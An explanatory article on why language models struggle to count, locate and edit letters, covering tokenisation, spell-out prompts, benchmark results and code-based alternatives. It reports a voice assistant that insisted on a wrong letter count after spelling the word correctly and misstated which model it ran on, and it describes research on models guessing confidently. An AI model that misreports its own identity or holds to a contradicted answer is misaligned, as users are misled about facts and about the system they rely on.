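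The English counting questions are also harder than those in CharBench. For example, Zhao and colleagues ask how many times i appears in *bursitis incendiary individualistic*, where the answer is nine. This helps explain why GPT-4o scored 89 per cent on letter counts in one benchmark and 40.5 per cent in the other. A published accuracy for counting letters is of little use unless the length of the strings and the range of the true counts are also given.

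Average accuracy at counting the words in a sentence fell from above 60 per cent for sentences of fewer than ten words to below 20 per cent for those of more than 75. When the models had to write a sentence with an exact number of words, average accuracy was below 10 per cent for requests of more than 75 words. Only o3 kept its accuracy between 80 and 100 per cent, for texts of up to about 250 words.

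## Prompts that make the model spell the word out

Models do worst on letter questions when they have to answer immediately. A prompt that makes the model write the word out letter by letter before answering can make it much more accurate, with no change to the model itself. When Xu and Ma asked GPT-4o to reason before answering, its accuracy at counting a letter in an English word rose from 82.4 to nearly 100 per cent.

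### Why spelling out helps

GPT-4 receives *strawberry* as *str*, *aw* and *berry*, and has to recall from training which letters these contain. If it first writes the word out letter by letter, each letter becomes its own token, and to find the r's it only has to compare each token with r. Models are good at spelling words out. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters, spelled 97.4 per cent of 814 one-token English words correctly, but often reported letters that were not in a word.

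Spelling a word out also lets the model keep a running count in the text. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) points out that counting goes one step at a time. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a fixed number of steps if it answers directly. A network could in principle add up many letters in a single layer, but training seldom produces one that does this reliably for long strings. Spelling out avoids this limit because the model writes the count so far after each letter, and that number is part of its input when it reaches the next one.

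Zhang and colleagues tested both benefits on GPT-4o mini, using random strings of a and b. The model had to count the a's, either directly or by keeping a running count through the string. They wrote each string in four ways, because the format determines how the string is split into tokens. Tokenisers usually group joined letters in twos, threes or fours, often attach a space to the letter that follows it, and make a letter in quotation marks its own token. The table gives the percentage of correct counts.

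| Form of the string | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abba | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| a b b a | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| a, b, b, a | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| "a", "b", "b", "a" | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

For the shorter strings, quoting the letters alone added 21 points and the running count alone added 16, but the two together added 67. The model needs both access to the individual letters and a way to keep count. With joined strings of 30 to 40 letters, the running count did worse than a direct answer.

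These strings are an extreme case, since a model can't have learned how to spell *bbaabbbabb*. With an ordinary word, the model can usually separate the letters itself.

### The procedure

1. Fix the definition. Say whether a capital counts as the same letter, and whether to include spaces, hyphens and apostrophes. *Co-operate* has nine letters but ten characters, and *Tibet* has either one t or two.
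2. Have the model write the word with one numbered letter per line.
3. Have it mark each match as it goes, with the count so far.
4. Have it take the total from the last mark or, for word length, from the last line number.
5. Have it give the answer last.

A prompt for counting the r's in *strawberry* could read: *Write "strawberry" with one letter per line, and number the letters. Ignore capitals. After each r, write in brackets how many r's there have been so far. Give the total on the last line.*

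| Line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
| r's so far | | | 1 | | | | | 2 | 3 | |

The direct answer, *3*, is one token, while the spelled-out reply takes about 40 by the rules of GPT-4's tokeniser. A plain line such as *1 s* needs three tokens (the number, the letter with its space, and the line break), a marked line such as *3 r (1)* needs five, and the answer line needs four. The extra length is negligible for one word, but spelling out a 500-word text at three tokens per letter and five letters per word would take about 7,500 tokens. The same lines also give the word's length (10) and the positions of the first and last r (3 and 9), so one spelling can be used to answer several questions.

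Numbering the letters makes some mistakes visible, though it doesn't prevent them. In one reply that Zhang and colleagues published, GPT-4o mini worked through a joined string of 20 letters but jumped from character 11 to 13, stopped at 18, and reported five a's instead of six. Anyone who knows the string's length can see from the numbering that something is wrong.

The order of the last two steps matters because a model writes its reply from left to right. The probability of a reply made up of the tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on is

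P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × P(x₃ | prompt, x₁, x₂) × …

If the answer is the first token the model generates, its probability depends only on the prompt, and the spelling that follows can't affect it. Such a reply uses as many tokens as one that spells the word first, but is no more accurate than a direct answer.

A wrong answer at the start can lead to faulty reasoning after it. Xiong and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether *hello* contains an *a*. The model answered yes, went through all five letters, correctly wrote that none of them was an *a*, and then concluded that the *a* was the fifth letter. The risk is smaller in reasoning mode, because the model writes its intermediate text before the visible reply.

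### Xu and Ma's case against the tokenisation explanation

In a study released in 2024 and published in 2025, Xu and Ma tested GPT-4o and eight open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters on 500 random English words. They asked the models how often a letter occurs in a word, whether the word contains a string such as *raw*, how long it is, and how many different letters it has.

The open models got between 27 and 61 per cent of the letter counts right. Always answering 1 would have scored at least 78 per cent, because the letter being counted occurred 1.22 times per word on average, so at most 22 per cent of the words can have had a count above one. The open models must often have counted too many. Llama 3, for example, found two a's in *confusable*.

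Xu and Ma then tested three popular explanations, including tokenisation. They reasoned that if tokenisation were to blame, models should improve when they can see the letters. They altered the words in thirteen ways. Ten changed the letters themselves, for example by deleting, swapping or shuffling them, and three put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. In a separate test, they bypassed the tokeniser and fed the word to the model as single-letter tokens. No alteration helped all the models, and the single-letter tokens left accuracy about the same or lower. Xu and Ma concluded that this refutes the tokenisation explanation.

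To test whether the models lack practice with letters, the researchers gave the models film reviews and other short texts one character at a time and asked for the sentiment. Accuracy dropped only slightly, so the researchers rejected this explanation too. They also found no clear link between errors and the number of different letters in a word, although accuracy fell once words reached about ten letters.

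What did work was reasoning. Xu and Ma compared four ways of getting a model to reason:

- asking it to reason step by step;
- taking the majority answer from five separate attempts;
- having the model criticise and revise its own answer;
- having it explore several lines of thought.

All four methods improved accuracy on all four questions. The majority vote did best across models, but going beyond five attempts brought no clear gain. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 wrote out *c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e* and found one *a*.

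Extra training on 10,000 examples was less dependable. It raised Llama 3's accuracy at counting letters from 34.6 to 70.4 per cent, but its accuracy on the other three questions fell, as did most of its scores on general benchmarks.

Uzan and Pinter point out a weakness in the test of the tokenisation explanation. An unfamiliar format could harm the model's performance enough to cancel the benefit of visible letters. Most of the thirteen alterations also left the letters joined, so the tokeniser could still group them.

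Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found signs of both effects. They fed Llama 3.1 its whole prompt as single-letter tokens and asked it to count the most common letter in strings that are normally one token. Accuracy rose from 66.5 to 73.5 per cent. But the same treatment lowered its scores on 19 of 20 general benchmarks. One of these was CUTE, the spelling benchmark by Edman and colleagues, where its score fell from 68.0 to 52.7.

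Zheng and colleagues also found that, before instruction training, models responded to single-letter tokens with misspelt text such as "I aam glade tio hear". The researchers infer that models process the unusual tokens as spelling mistakes. Instruction-trained models seem to process them the same way, but they reply in normal English because they have learned not to copy the style of the question.

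Xu and Ma's experiments show that separating a word's letters is not enough for a correct count. They tested letter separation and reasoning individually, whereas Zhang and colleagues' large gain came from combining the two.

### What a model does with separated letters

A model that receives a word as single letters can still recover the whole word internally. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three open models multiple-choice questions as single characters, without word boundaries. At every layer, they compared the model's internal state at each character with the embedding of every token in its vocabulary and listed the five best matches. A word's normal token counted as recovered if it appeared anywhere in these lists.

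At their best layers, Gemma 2 recovered about 96 per cent of the normal tokens, Llama 3.2 recovered 56 to 71 per cent, and Qwen2.5 recovered 51 to 55 per cent. Long tokens were harder to rebuild, with Qwen2.5 recovering 86 per cent of two-letter tokens but only 39 per cent of those with five or more letters.

The models also use the rebuilt words. Yang and colleagues subtracted the part of the internal state that pointed towards the recovered token. Accuracy dropped substantially when they did this from the early layers onwards, but changed little when they started from later layers. Recovery also weakened when they stopped the letters of a word from attending to each other in the first five layers.

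Xiong and colleagues had seen something similar in Gemma 2. They compared the model's internal state for a normal word with its states for versions that had spaces between some or all of the letters. In the later layers, the fully spaced version, *i n f o r m a t i o n*, was closer to the normal word than a partly spaced one such as *in for mation*. Anyone separating letters by hand should therefore separate all of them.

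A good score on Xu and Ma's sentiment test is not evidence that a model has practice with letters, because a model that turns the letters back into words can judge a review without reasoning about any letter.

Yang and colleagues tested only questions about meaning, but their results suggest that separating the letters for a letter question makes them available but doesn't make the model use them. The model may rebuild *strawberry* and answer from what it has learned about the word. An instruction to go through the letters one at a time should counteract this, because each step depends on a particular letter.

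### Editing a word in three stages

Changing a word's letters is harder than counting them, because the model must also write the result. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4o had to insert an *a* after every *e* in *intelligence*, but it wrote *intellaigenca* instead of *intealligeancea*.

Their method, divide and conquer, has the model spell the word out, edit the separate letters, and then join them again. They tested it on the 1,000 most frequent English words by asking the model to delete every occurrence of a letter, insert another letter after it, or replace it. Each cell below shows exact-match accuracy, first with a general request to reason step by step and then with the three stages.

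| Model | Delete | Insert | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 → 94.8 | 5.0 → 89.8 | 50.6 → 93.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.1 → 91.8 | 46.2 → 81.3 | 78.8 → 91.6 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 50.4 → 72.2 | 12.4 → 63.8 | 31.0 → 73.2 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 58.4 → 76.9 | 10.2 → 51.0 | 44.4 → 69.4 |

The three stages performed best in every comparison, by the widest margin on insertion. All four models are from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may need less help.

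Most of the remaining errors come from the last stage, rejoining the letters. Xiong and colleagues measured each stage separately and found accuracy of 99.3 per cent for spelling, 89.6 for editing and 63.6 for rejoining. They don't name the model, but the last figure is too low for it to be either of the OpenAI models. Models tend to "correct" the edited word into a real one, so that *iclude* becomes *include* again. A user who needs many edited words can ask the model to leave the spaces between the letters, then remove them with search and replace.

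### Choosing a prompt

Letting the model separate the letters is convenient because one prompt works for every word, and it is reliable for common words. It is safer for the user to separate the letters of product codes, rare names and random strings, which the model is more likely to misspell. The best separator varies. With a running count on strings of 30 to 40 letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.6 per cent when the letters were joined, 87.3 when they were in quotation marks and 91.4 when only commas separated them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the quotation marks made its written reasoning too long.

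The wording of the question matters more than Xu and Ma concluded. They tried four rewordings of each question, plus a version rewritten by Claude, and found none that helped consistently. But Llama 3's accuracy at counting a letter ranged from 22.4 to 55.4 per cent across the versions. When the task was to count the different letters, Claude's version asked for nothing but the number, and GPT-4o's score fell from 89.2 to 52.8, probably because the model could not spell the word out before answering. Prompts whose output goes into a spreadsheet often ask for "only the number". It is safer to let the model write out its working and ask for the result on a marked last line.

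Putting the question before the word, so that the model reads the word with the question already in context, probably doesn't help. Acharya and colleagues found that this changed a model's internal encoding of the word no more than arbitrarily changing the opening words did.

Worked examples help fix the output format but don't reliably raise accuracy. In Xu and Ma's tests, four or eight examples slightly improved the open models' letter counts but lowered most models' scores for counting distinct letters. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 replaced letters correctly 66.3 per cent of the time after one example and 43.9 per cent after four. Their examples showed only the question and the finished word, which may have encouraged the model to answer without spelling the word out. Examples should therefore include the spelling steps.

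A general instruction such as "think step by step" takes no preparation, and GPT-4o needed nothing more to count letters in ordinary words. Weaker models and longer strings need a prompt that sets out the steps. Zhang and colleagues compared a general instruction with one that prescribed a running count, using quoted strings of 30 to 40 letters. The running-count prompt raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 34.9 to 56.1 per cent for a's and from 42.7 to 70.8 per cent for b's. The comparison slightly favours that prompt, because the general one also told the model to output the result directly, which may have cut its reasoning short.

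Reasoning mode needs no special prompt, and it suits mixed tasks in which the user can't write out the steps in advance. However, *SubTokenTest* showed that it can use many times more tokens, and Larni and colleagues found that it sometimes lowers accuracy on questions a model already answers well. The user still has to define what to count, because reasoning can't settle whether a hyphen should be included.

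A short trial on 50 or 100 words with known answers will show which option suits a given model. The comparison is fairest if only the way of answering differs. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) does this by giving the model a sequence of letters one at a time, then having it answer from the same history once directly and once after reasoning.

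## Limits that prompting cannot remove

A good prompt removes some causes of letter errors and makes others rarer by using more tokens. It has no effect on the rest, so rewording the prompt to fix them is wasted effort.

| Limit | What a prompt does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers before it has done any working | Removes it | The prompt can ask for the answer last |
| It is unclear whether hyphens or capitals count, or whether positions start at 0 or 1 | Removes it | The prompt can state the rule |
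| Tokens hide the letters of common words | Nearly removes it in strong models | These models spell common words correctly |
| The model miscounts letters it has spelled correctly | Reduces it, for more tokens | A running count helps, but any step can fail |
| The text is long | Reduces errors, for many more tokens | Every letter needs at least one token |
| The tokeniser splits words into fragments | Leaves it in place | The prompt passes through the same tokeniser |
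| The model misspells rare strings | Leaves it in place, unless the user types the letters separately | The spelling comes from training |
| Wrong answers look like right ones | Leaves it in place | The model writes both equally fluently |
| The task allows no intermediate text | Leaves it in place | The model has nowhere to spell the word |

### What a prompt leaves in place

The tokeniser splits a prompt by the same fixed merges as any other text. An instruction to read a word letter by letter adds tokens to the input, but the word's own tokens stay the same. Typing *s t r a w b e r r y* produces different tokens because it is a different string. Boman therefore describes separated letters as an aid to the model, not as another tokenisation of the same word. To feed a model different tokens for the same string, a user needs direct access to its input, as Zheng and colleagues had with Llama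 3.1.

Users also change a word's tokens without meaning to when they vary its capitals, spacing or punctuation. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* lists 16 such ways of writing *strawberry*, which together use 22 different GPT-4 tokens. *Apple* has 11 versions in GPT-4's vocabulary. The model has to learn the spelling of each version, and it may learn some better than others. A prompt that works for a word after a space could therefore fail for the same word in brackets.

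When the model does the spelling, it relies on what it learned in training, and no instruction can supply a spelling it never learned. LLaMA3-8B, the best speller that Hiraoka and Inui tested, still got about one token in 18 wrong. Some of their test tokens were fragments such as *somew* and *immedi*, which hardly ever appear as words on their own. They left out models of around three billion parameters because these spelled too poorly to study. A spelling error is hard to notice later, because the model can count the letters of the misspelt word without making a mistake. Product codes, unusual names and foreign words carry the most risk.

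Users also get little warning that an answer is wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked models how many D's are in DEEPSEEK (there is one) and told them to give the number only if they knew it. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten separate attempts. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers train and score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores more on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who optimise for such scores end up with models that guess, and in this test a request in the prompt did not undo that.

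Asking several times would not have helped either, because a majority vote over DeepSeek-V3's ten replies would have chosen 2 or 3, both of which are wrong. Inconsistent answers are a useful warning, but a model may also repeat the same error on every attempt.

Relying on the model's stated confidence is not safe either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user but as high as 60 per cent when it was the model's own. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models were usually less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, but their confidence in wrong answers was often still high, and in one DeepSeek setting the average confidence was nearly identical for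 both.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence followed accuracy more closely in reasoning models, although models were still overconfident on some tasks, such as logic puzzles. Most of this evidence comes from questions unrelated to letters. For letter tasks, it may be reasonable to check low-confidence answers first, but high confidence is a poor reason to skip the check.

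Finally, some uses of a language model give it no chance to spell words out before it produces a result. Search systems often turn each passage into a single list of numbers and compare these lists. Each list is also called an embedding, though it represents a whole passage rather than one token. The model writes no text while computing it. A classifier that must return one label, such as yes or no, has the same problem because its first output token is already the answer.

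Datta and colleagues tested something close to the one-label case by requiring a letter count as the next token, and their small models did little better than guessing. Larger models may do better. Passage embeddings have a further problem because they are usually made without a question about word length, and Acharya and colleagues could hardly detect word length until the prompt asked for it. A search over embeddings for reviews with unusually long words would therefore probably fail.

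### Counting wrongly after spelling correctly

In September 2026, a video spread online in which ChatGPT's voice mode miscounted the e's in *seventeen*, which has four. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that it said there were three, spelled the word aloud correctly, and concluded, "Those are three e's." The user, a content creator known as Husk, pointed out several times that it had just spelled out four, but the voice mode still said three at the end of the conversation.

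It had also told Husk that it ran on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied to the video that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to stronger models but had not done so here. Husk asked why a user's repeated objections did not trigger a handoff, and the employee called that a good point. Husk had already asked the model the original question on 8 July, just after GPT-Live-1 came out, and it answered "two", according to *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026).

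The model spelled the word correctly but still reported the wrong total, which rules out the usual explanation that it did not know the letters. It did not number the e's as it spelled, and it seems to have answered first and then used the spelling to justify that answer. The prompts described earlier would address both problems, but the user cannot directly control which model answers. Asking the voice mode to check its answer did not bring in a stronger model.

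One video is not enough to tell how often this happens, and people share such clips because they show failures. GPT-Live-1 also listens and talks at the same time, so its errors may differ from those of a model that reads typed text.

Text models can fail to use their own working too. In one example from *PACUTE* (2026), a benchmark of letter and word-part tasks in Filipino, the model Qwen3-8B had to insert *in* into a word. Its reasoning correctly built *kinain* from *k*, *in* and *ain*, but then rejected this result, and the model gave *kalinin* as its final answer. Boman explains that a prompt can't exclude such errors because the intermediate text may be wrong, and the later computation may not use it.

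Longer counts fail more often. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) asked models to count up to 20 target items in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Reasoning kept the counts accurate over a wider range, but accuracy still fell when a large count was combined with a long passage. If each of N steps fails independently with probability γ, then

P(correct count) ≈ (1 − γ)^N

With 20 steps and a 1 per cent chance of failure at each, the count is right 82 per cent of the time. A longer passage makes errors more likely because it adds steps and raises the failure rate γ at each one.

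Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested counting in a task that required no reading or recall. They gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as a's separated by commas, and measured the longest row each model could usually count exactly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 was almost always right up to 317 items and then failed within a narrow range of lengths. The wrong answers often looked plausible. Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors beyond its limit, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low.

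Dai and Fan ran 77 models with reasoning on and off and found that the median change in the limit was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Their explanation is that a note such as "25 so far" is useful only if the model can find the place in the input where it made the note, and identical items give it no way to identify that place.

Ordinary words are easier because their letters differ and numbered lines mark the model's place. The result applies more directly to long runs of one character and to repetitive strings such as some DNA sequences, where the model may have no reliable way to keep its place even with a careful prompt.

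### What a long text costs

Larni and colleagues asked models to copy text from documents by character position. The English documents averaged 321 words and 2,128 characters, or about 532 tokens at four characters per token. Spelling out such a document with one token per character, including spaces, takes 2,128 tokens, four times as many. Numbering each character on its own line takes about three tokens per character, or 6,384. The true figure is somewhat higher because GPT-4's tokeniser splits line numbers above 999 into two tokens.

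The computation grows even faster because it depends on the number of token pairs. The next table counts the document and its spelling together, but not the instructions.

| Method | Tokens written | Total tokens | Pairs of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the document without spelling it | 0 | 532 | 0.14 million |
| Write one token per character | 2,128 | 2,660 | 3.5 million |
| Write one numbered character per line | 6,384 | 6,916 | 24 million |

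This is practical for one document. For 10,000 documents, the model would write about 64 million tokens in the numbered version. Splitting each document into ten parts would cut the pairs for the unnumbered version to about a tenth, but the model would still write just as many tokens, and someone would have to add up ten subtotals for each one.

Using the tokens to spell out every character doesn't guarantee a correct result. If the model gets one character in 1,000 wrong and the errors are independent, it spells all 2,128 correctly only 12 per cent of the time. At one error in 10,000, that rises to 81 per cent. A few errors hardly change the average word length, and they may partly cancel in a letter count, but in a position task one missing character shifts every later position by one.

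Spelling out a document also resembles copying it into another format, which is difficult for current models. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to copy strings of 0s and 1s, and to convert lists of measurements into lists for a computer program. The binary strings ran from about 130 to 4,000 tokens, far below the models' input limits. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy often dropped well below 50 per cent on the longer ones.

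Wen and colleagues think a model copies by finding an earlier place where the last few tokens also occurred and writing whatever came next there. Repeated passages offer several such places, so the model can jump to the wrong one. To support this, they built strings of 1,000 tokens from a short repeated block, flipped some tokens at random, and found that models failed more often when more of the repetition was left intact. They chose repetitive strings on purpose, so ordinary prose should be easier to copy, but server logs, tables of numbers and genetic data are closer to their tests.

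### Are the limits absolute?

Some people call language models blind to characters because their input consists of token numbers instead of letters. The model has to recall a word's letters from what it learned about the token in training, whereas a reader can see them. On this view, better training can improve that recall but will never let the model see the letters.

Larni and colleagues support a version of this view. They write that the tokeniser makes English words opaque, and they attribute nearly all the small errors in word length to tokens of several letters. For example, Gemma4-31B receives *osphresiology* as *osph*, *res* and *iology*, and it counted 14 letters instead of 13. This is weak evidence by itself, because almost every English word contains such a token, including the words the models measured correctly.

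Others attribute these errors to a gap in training. Someone who hears the word *strawberry* can't see its letters either, but can still spell it and count the r's. A model that had learned every token's spelling could in principle do the same, since letter counts add up across tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* takes this position, arguing that tokenisation makes spelling inefficient to learn because the model must relearn it for each version of a word. Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing also points to training, because a model that had learned to admit uncertainty would make fewer confident errors even if it spelled no better.

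Results on short strings count against the strong form of the blindness claim, which holds that models cannot access letters at all. Larni and colleagues tested models with 27 billion parameters or more on word length, letter presence, palindromes and finding the longest string. With four worked examples, 25 of the 32 scores were 90 per cent or higher. GPT-5 also solved most of the editing tasks in *SubTokenTest*.

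Training has done less to improve long counts. Dai and Fan found that the median counting limit rose only 1.6-fold across the release years they covered, while the amount of text models can take in grew about 80-fold. Letters hidden inside tokens can't explain this failure, because the items were identical and the model did not need to know how anything was spelled. Some apparent failures to see letters in a long text are probably due to a general difficulty with exact counting.

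The two explanations may also apply to different questions. Uzan and Pinter found that long tokens made letters harder to locate, as the blindness view predicts, but that how a word was tokenised had little bearing on how well models counted its letters. They describe earlier research as contradictory, with some studies treating tokenisation as crucial and others as insignificant.

Proofs about what such networks can compute don't settle the dispute because, as Boman points out, they depend on assumptions about numerical precision, depth and the amount of intermediate text.

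A strong model will usually answer a short letter question correctly, often at low cost. However, a correct answer isn't guaranteed, the cost rises steeply with the length of the text, and a user can't tell from the answer alone whether it is wrong.

Boman proposes an experiment that would separate the explanations more cleanly. A model would answer the same letter question directly, after spelling the word itself, after seeing a correct spelling supplied by the experimenter, after seeing a spelling with a small error, and after seeing irrelevant text of the same length. If a correct spelling raised accuracy and a small error lowered it again, the model would be using the letters, and its direct answers would be failing because it lacked access to them. If the correct spelling made no difference, the model would be failing at the counting, as it seems to have done with *seventeen*.

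## Computing letter properties with code and checking the results

An ordinary program works directly on characters, without a tokeniser. It can measure 5,000 words in a fraction of a second and gets the same result on every run. But the spelling of *anvil* doesn't show that the word names a solid object, which a language model can easily judge. A task that involves both spelling and meaning therefore works best when code handles everything that depends on characters and the model judges the rest. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) make much the same division in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, using text for meaning and common sense, and code for exact calculation and operations on symbols.

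### A word list from start to finish

Suppose a psychologist has a list of 5,000 English words and wants the concrete nouns that have five to seven letters and no e. A concrete noun names something people can perceive directly, so *anvil* qualifies but *logic* doesn't. Code can check the length and the missing e, but the model has to judge whether a word is a noun and how concrete it is.

This Python program does the letter part. It reads a file with one word per line.

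```python
import unicodedata

def letters(word):
    word = unicodedata.normalize("NFC", word).lower()
    return [c for c in word if c.isalpha()]

with open("words.txt", encoding="utf-8") as f:
    words = {line.strip() for line in f}

kept = [w for w in sorted(words)
        if 5 <= len(letters(w)) <= 7 and "e" not in letters(w)]

print(len(kept))
```

The function `letters` turns a word into a list of its lower-case letters and leaves out hyphens, apostrophes and spaces. The program then keeps the words that meet both conditions and prints how many there are.

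That number depends on the list. If 40 per cent of the words have five to seven letters, and 45 per cent of those have no e, the code keeps 5,000 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 900 words. Assuming one model call per word for each question, the possible procedures compare as follows.

| Procedure | Model calls |
|---|---|
| The model checks the letters, then rates the words that pass | about 5,900 |
| The model rates every word, then code checks the letters | 5,000 |
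| Code checks the letters, then the model rates the words that pass | 900 |
| As above, but a table of human ratings already covers 90 per cent of those words | 90 |

Having the model check the letters is also the least accurate procedure. If it judged each word correctly 98 per cent of the time, it would keep 882 of the 900 suitable words and wrongly add 82 of the 4,100 others, so about one word in twelve on the list would break the rules. A careful reader could find those 82 words but could not notice the 18 suitable ones that are missing.

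Human concreteness ratings can replace most of the model's. According to *Machine individuality* (2026), such ratings exist for 37,056 English words, each rated by at least 25 people. The model then only has to rate words that have no human rating.

For those words, the psychologist can adapt a prompt from *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024), which asks for a rating from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). The study compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings of 62,889 English expressions. They differed by more than 1.75 points on only ten expressions, and the model gave the lower rating on nine of these, including *sit on the fence* and *hold water*. The model probably rated the figurative meaning, while some people pictured the literal one.

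The study advises using the rank order of a model's ratings instead of the raw scores, because models and people use the scale differently. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), people rated *bicycle* 6.81 and *bid* 3.42 for concreteness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o gave 7 and 2.96, but a three-billion-parameter model gave 4.73 and 4.50. With a cut-off at the midpoint of 4, the smaller model's score would class *bid* as a concrete noun.

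A word's rank depends on which other words the model rated, so the most concrete third of the 900 filtered words is not the most concrete third of the full list. A simple remedy is to add 50 to 100 words that already have human ratings, and to put the cut-off where it best separates the concrete words among them from the abstract ones.

### What counts as a letter, and as a word

A program can get a word's length wrong if it counts bytes or code points (entries in Unicode's list of characters) instead of letters. *München* has seven letters but takes up eight bytes in UTF-8, because ü needs two. A file can also store ü as either one code point or two, a plain u followed by one for the dots, and both versions look the same on screen.

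| Text | Characters a reader sees | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| München, with ü as one code point | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| München, with ü as u plus dots | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| The rainbow flag emoji | 1 | 4 | 14 |

Python's `len()` counts code points, as UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Text Segmentation* explains, so it returns 7 or 8 for *München* depending on whether the file stores *ü* as one code point or two. The program above avoids this by normalising the text to NFC, which joins a letter and its accent into a single code point wherever Unicode has one.

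The Unicode Consortium publishes default rules for grouping code points into the characters that readers perceive, but these rules don't fit every language. A 2023 proposal to the Consortium, *Setting expectations for grapheme clusters*, asked it to stop assuming that the groups match what readers see as one character, and pointed to the scripts of South and South-East Asia. For those scripts, a researcher should ask someone who reads the language what counts as a letter.

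Before running the program on a full list, it is worth trying a few words that are likely to cause trouble:

| Word | What the program does | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | Drops it, because it contains an e | Keeping it, because the code looks only for a small e |
| co-pilot | Counts 7 letters and keeps it | Dropping it, because the hyphen counts as an eighth |
| résumé | Counts 6 letters and keeps it, because é is not e | Dropping it, because the file stores é as e plus an accent |
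| Fußball | Counts 7 letters and keeps it | Dropping it, because Python's `casefold()` turns ß into ss |

The researcher can decide whether é counts as an e, but the rule should not depend on how someone saved the file. The program still misses some errors. For example, a word copied from the web would pass the filter if it contained the Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like e.

In running text, the code also has to decide where words begin and end, which can change the result more than any accent. The sentence *The well-known author's e-mail didn't arrive* has 35 letters however a program divides it, but the average word length varies widely:

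| Where the program splits | Words | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| At spaces only | 6 | 5.8 |
| At spaces and hyphens | 8 | 4.4 |
| At everything that is not a letter | 10 | 3.5 |

Splitting at everything that is not a letter produces "words" such as *s* and *t*. Any of the three rules gives comparable figures if the researcher applies it to every text and reports it. An average from one program can differ from a published average from another for reasons unrelated to the texts.

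### Letting the model run the code

In many chat products, the model can write a program, have a separate system run it, and read the output before answering. This avoids errors caused by tokenisation, provided that the model does run a program, the program is correct, and the answer matches its output.

Chen and colleagues tested this in 2024 on questions such as how many r's are in *strawberry* and where they are. They posed each question with no further instruction, with a request to reason in text, and with a request to answer in code, which they then ran. OpenAI's models also had optional use of a code tool. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

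| Model | Question only | Reasoning in text | Told to write code | Code tool, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 | 71 | 100 | 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 78 | 100 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 44 | 100 | 70 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2 | 9 | 100 | not tested |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 3 | 82 | not tested |

When GPT-4o could choose whether to use code, it answered 10 per cent of the questions without it and got half of those wrong. That explains only part of the gap, because 6 per cent of its answers were wrong even though it had used code. GPT-4o-mini ran code every time and still got 13 per cent wrong. Chen and colleagues don't explain these errors, but on other tasks they found programs that merely printed an answer the model had already worked out in text. Another possible cause is that the model wrote the final answer itself when it used the code tool, whereas the program's output was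 the answer when the model was told to write code.

In another experiment, they gave each model its own text and code answers to the same question and asked it for a final one. On the letter questions, Claude 3 Sonnet's score fell from 100 per cent with code alone to 74 per cent, and GPT-3.5's fell from 100 to 67. This suggests that an exact result should go straight into the data, without a model reviewing it.

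Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *CodeSteer*, rebuilt the letter task with new questions. Without code, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 answered 61 and 52 per cent correctly, and GPT-4o answered 12 per cent. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent when told to write code and 89 per cent when it could choose whether to. Stronger models now answer many letter questions correctly without tools, so the gap between answering with and without code is probably smaller. A search found no 2026 test of how often models choose to use code for letter questions, but recent studies of other tasks show that each step of using code can still fail.

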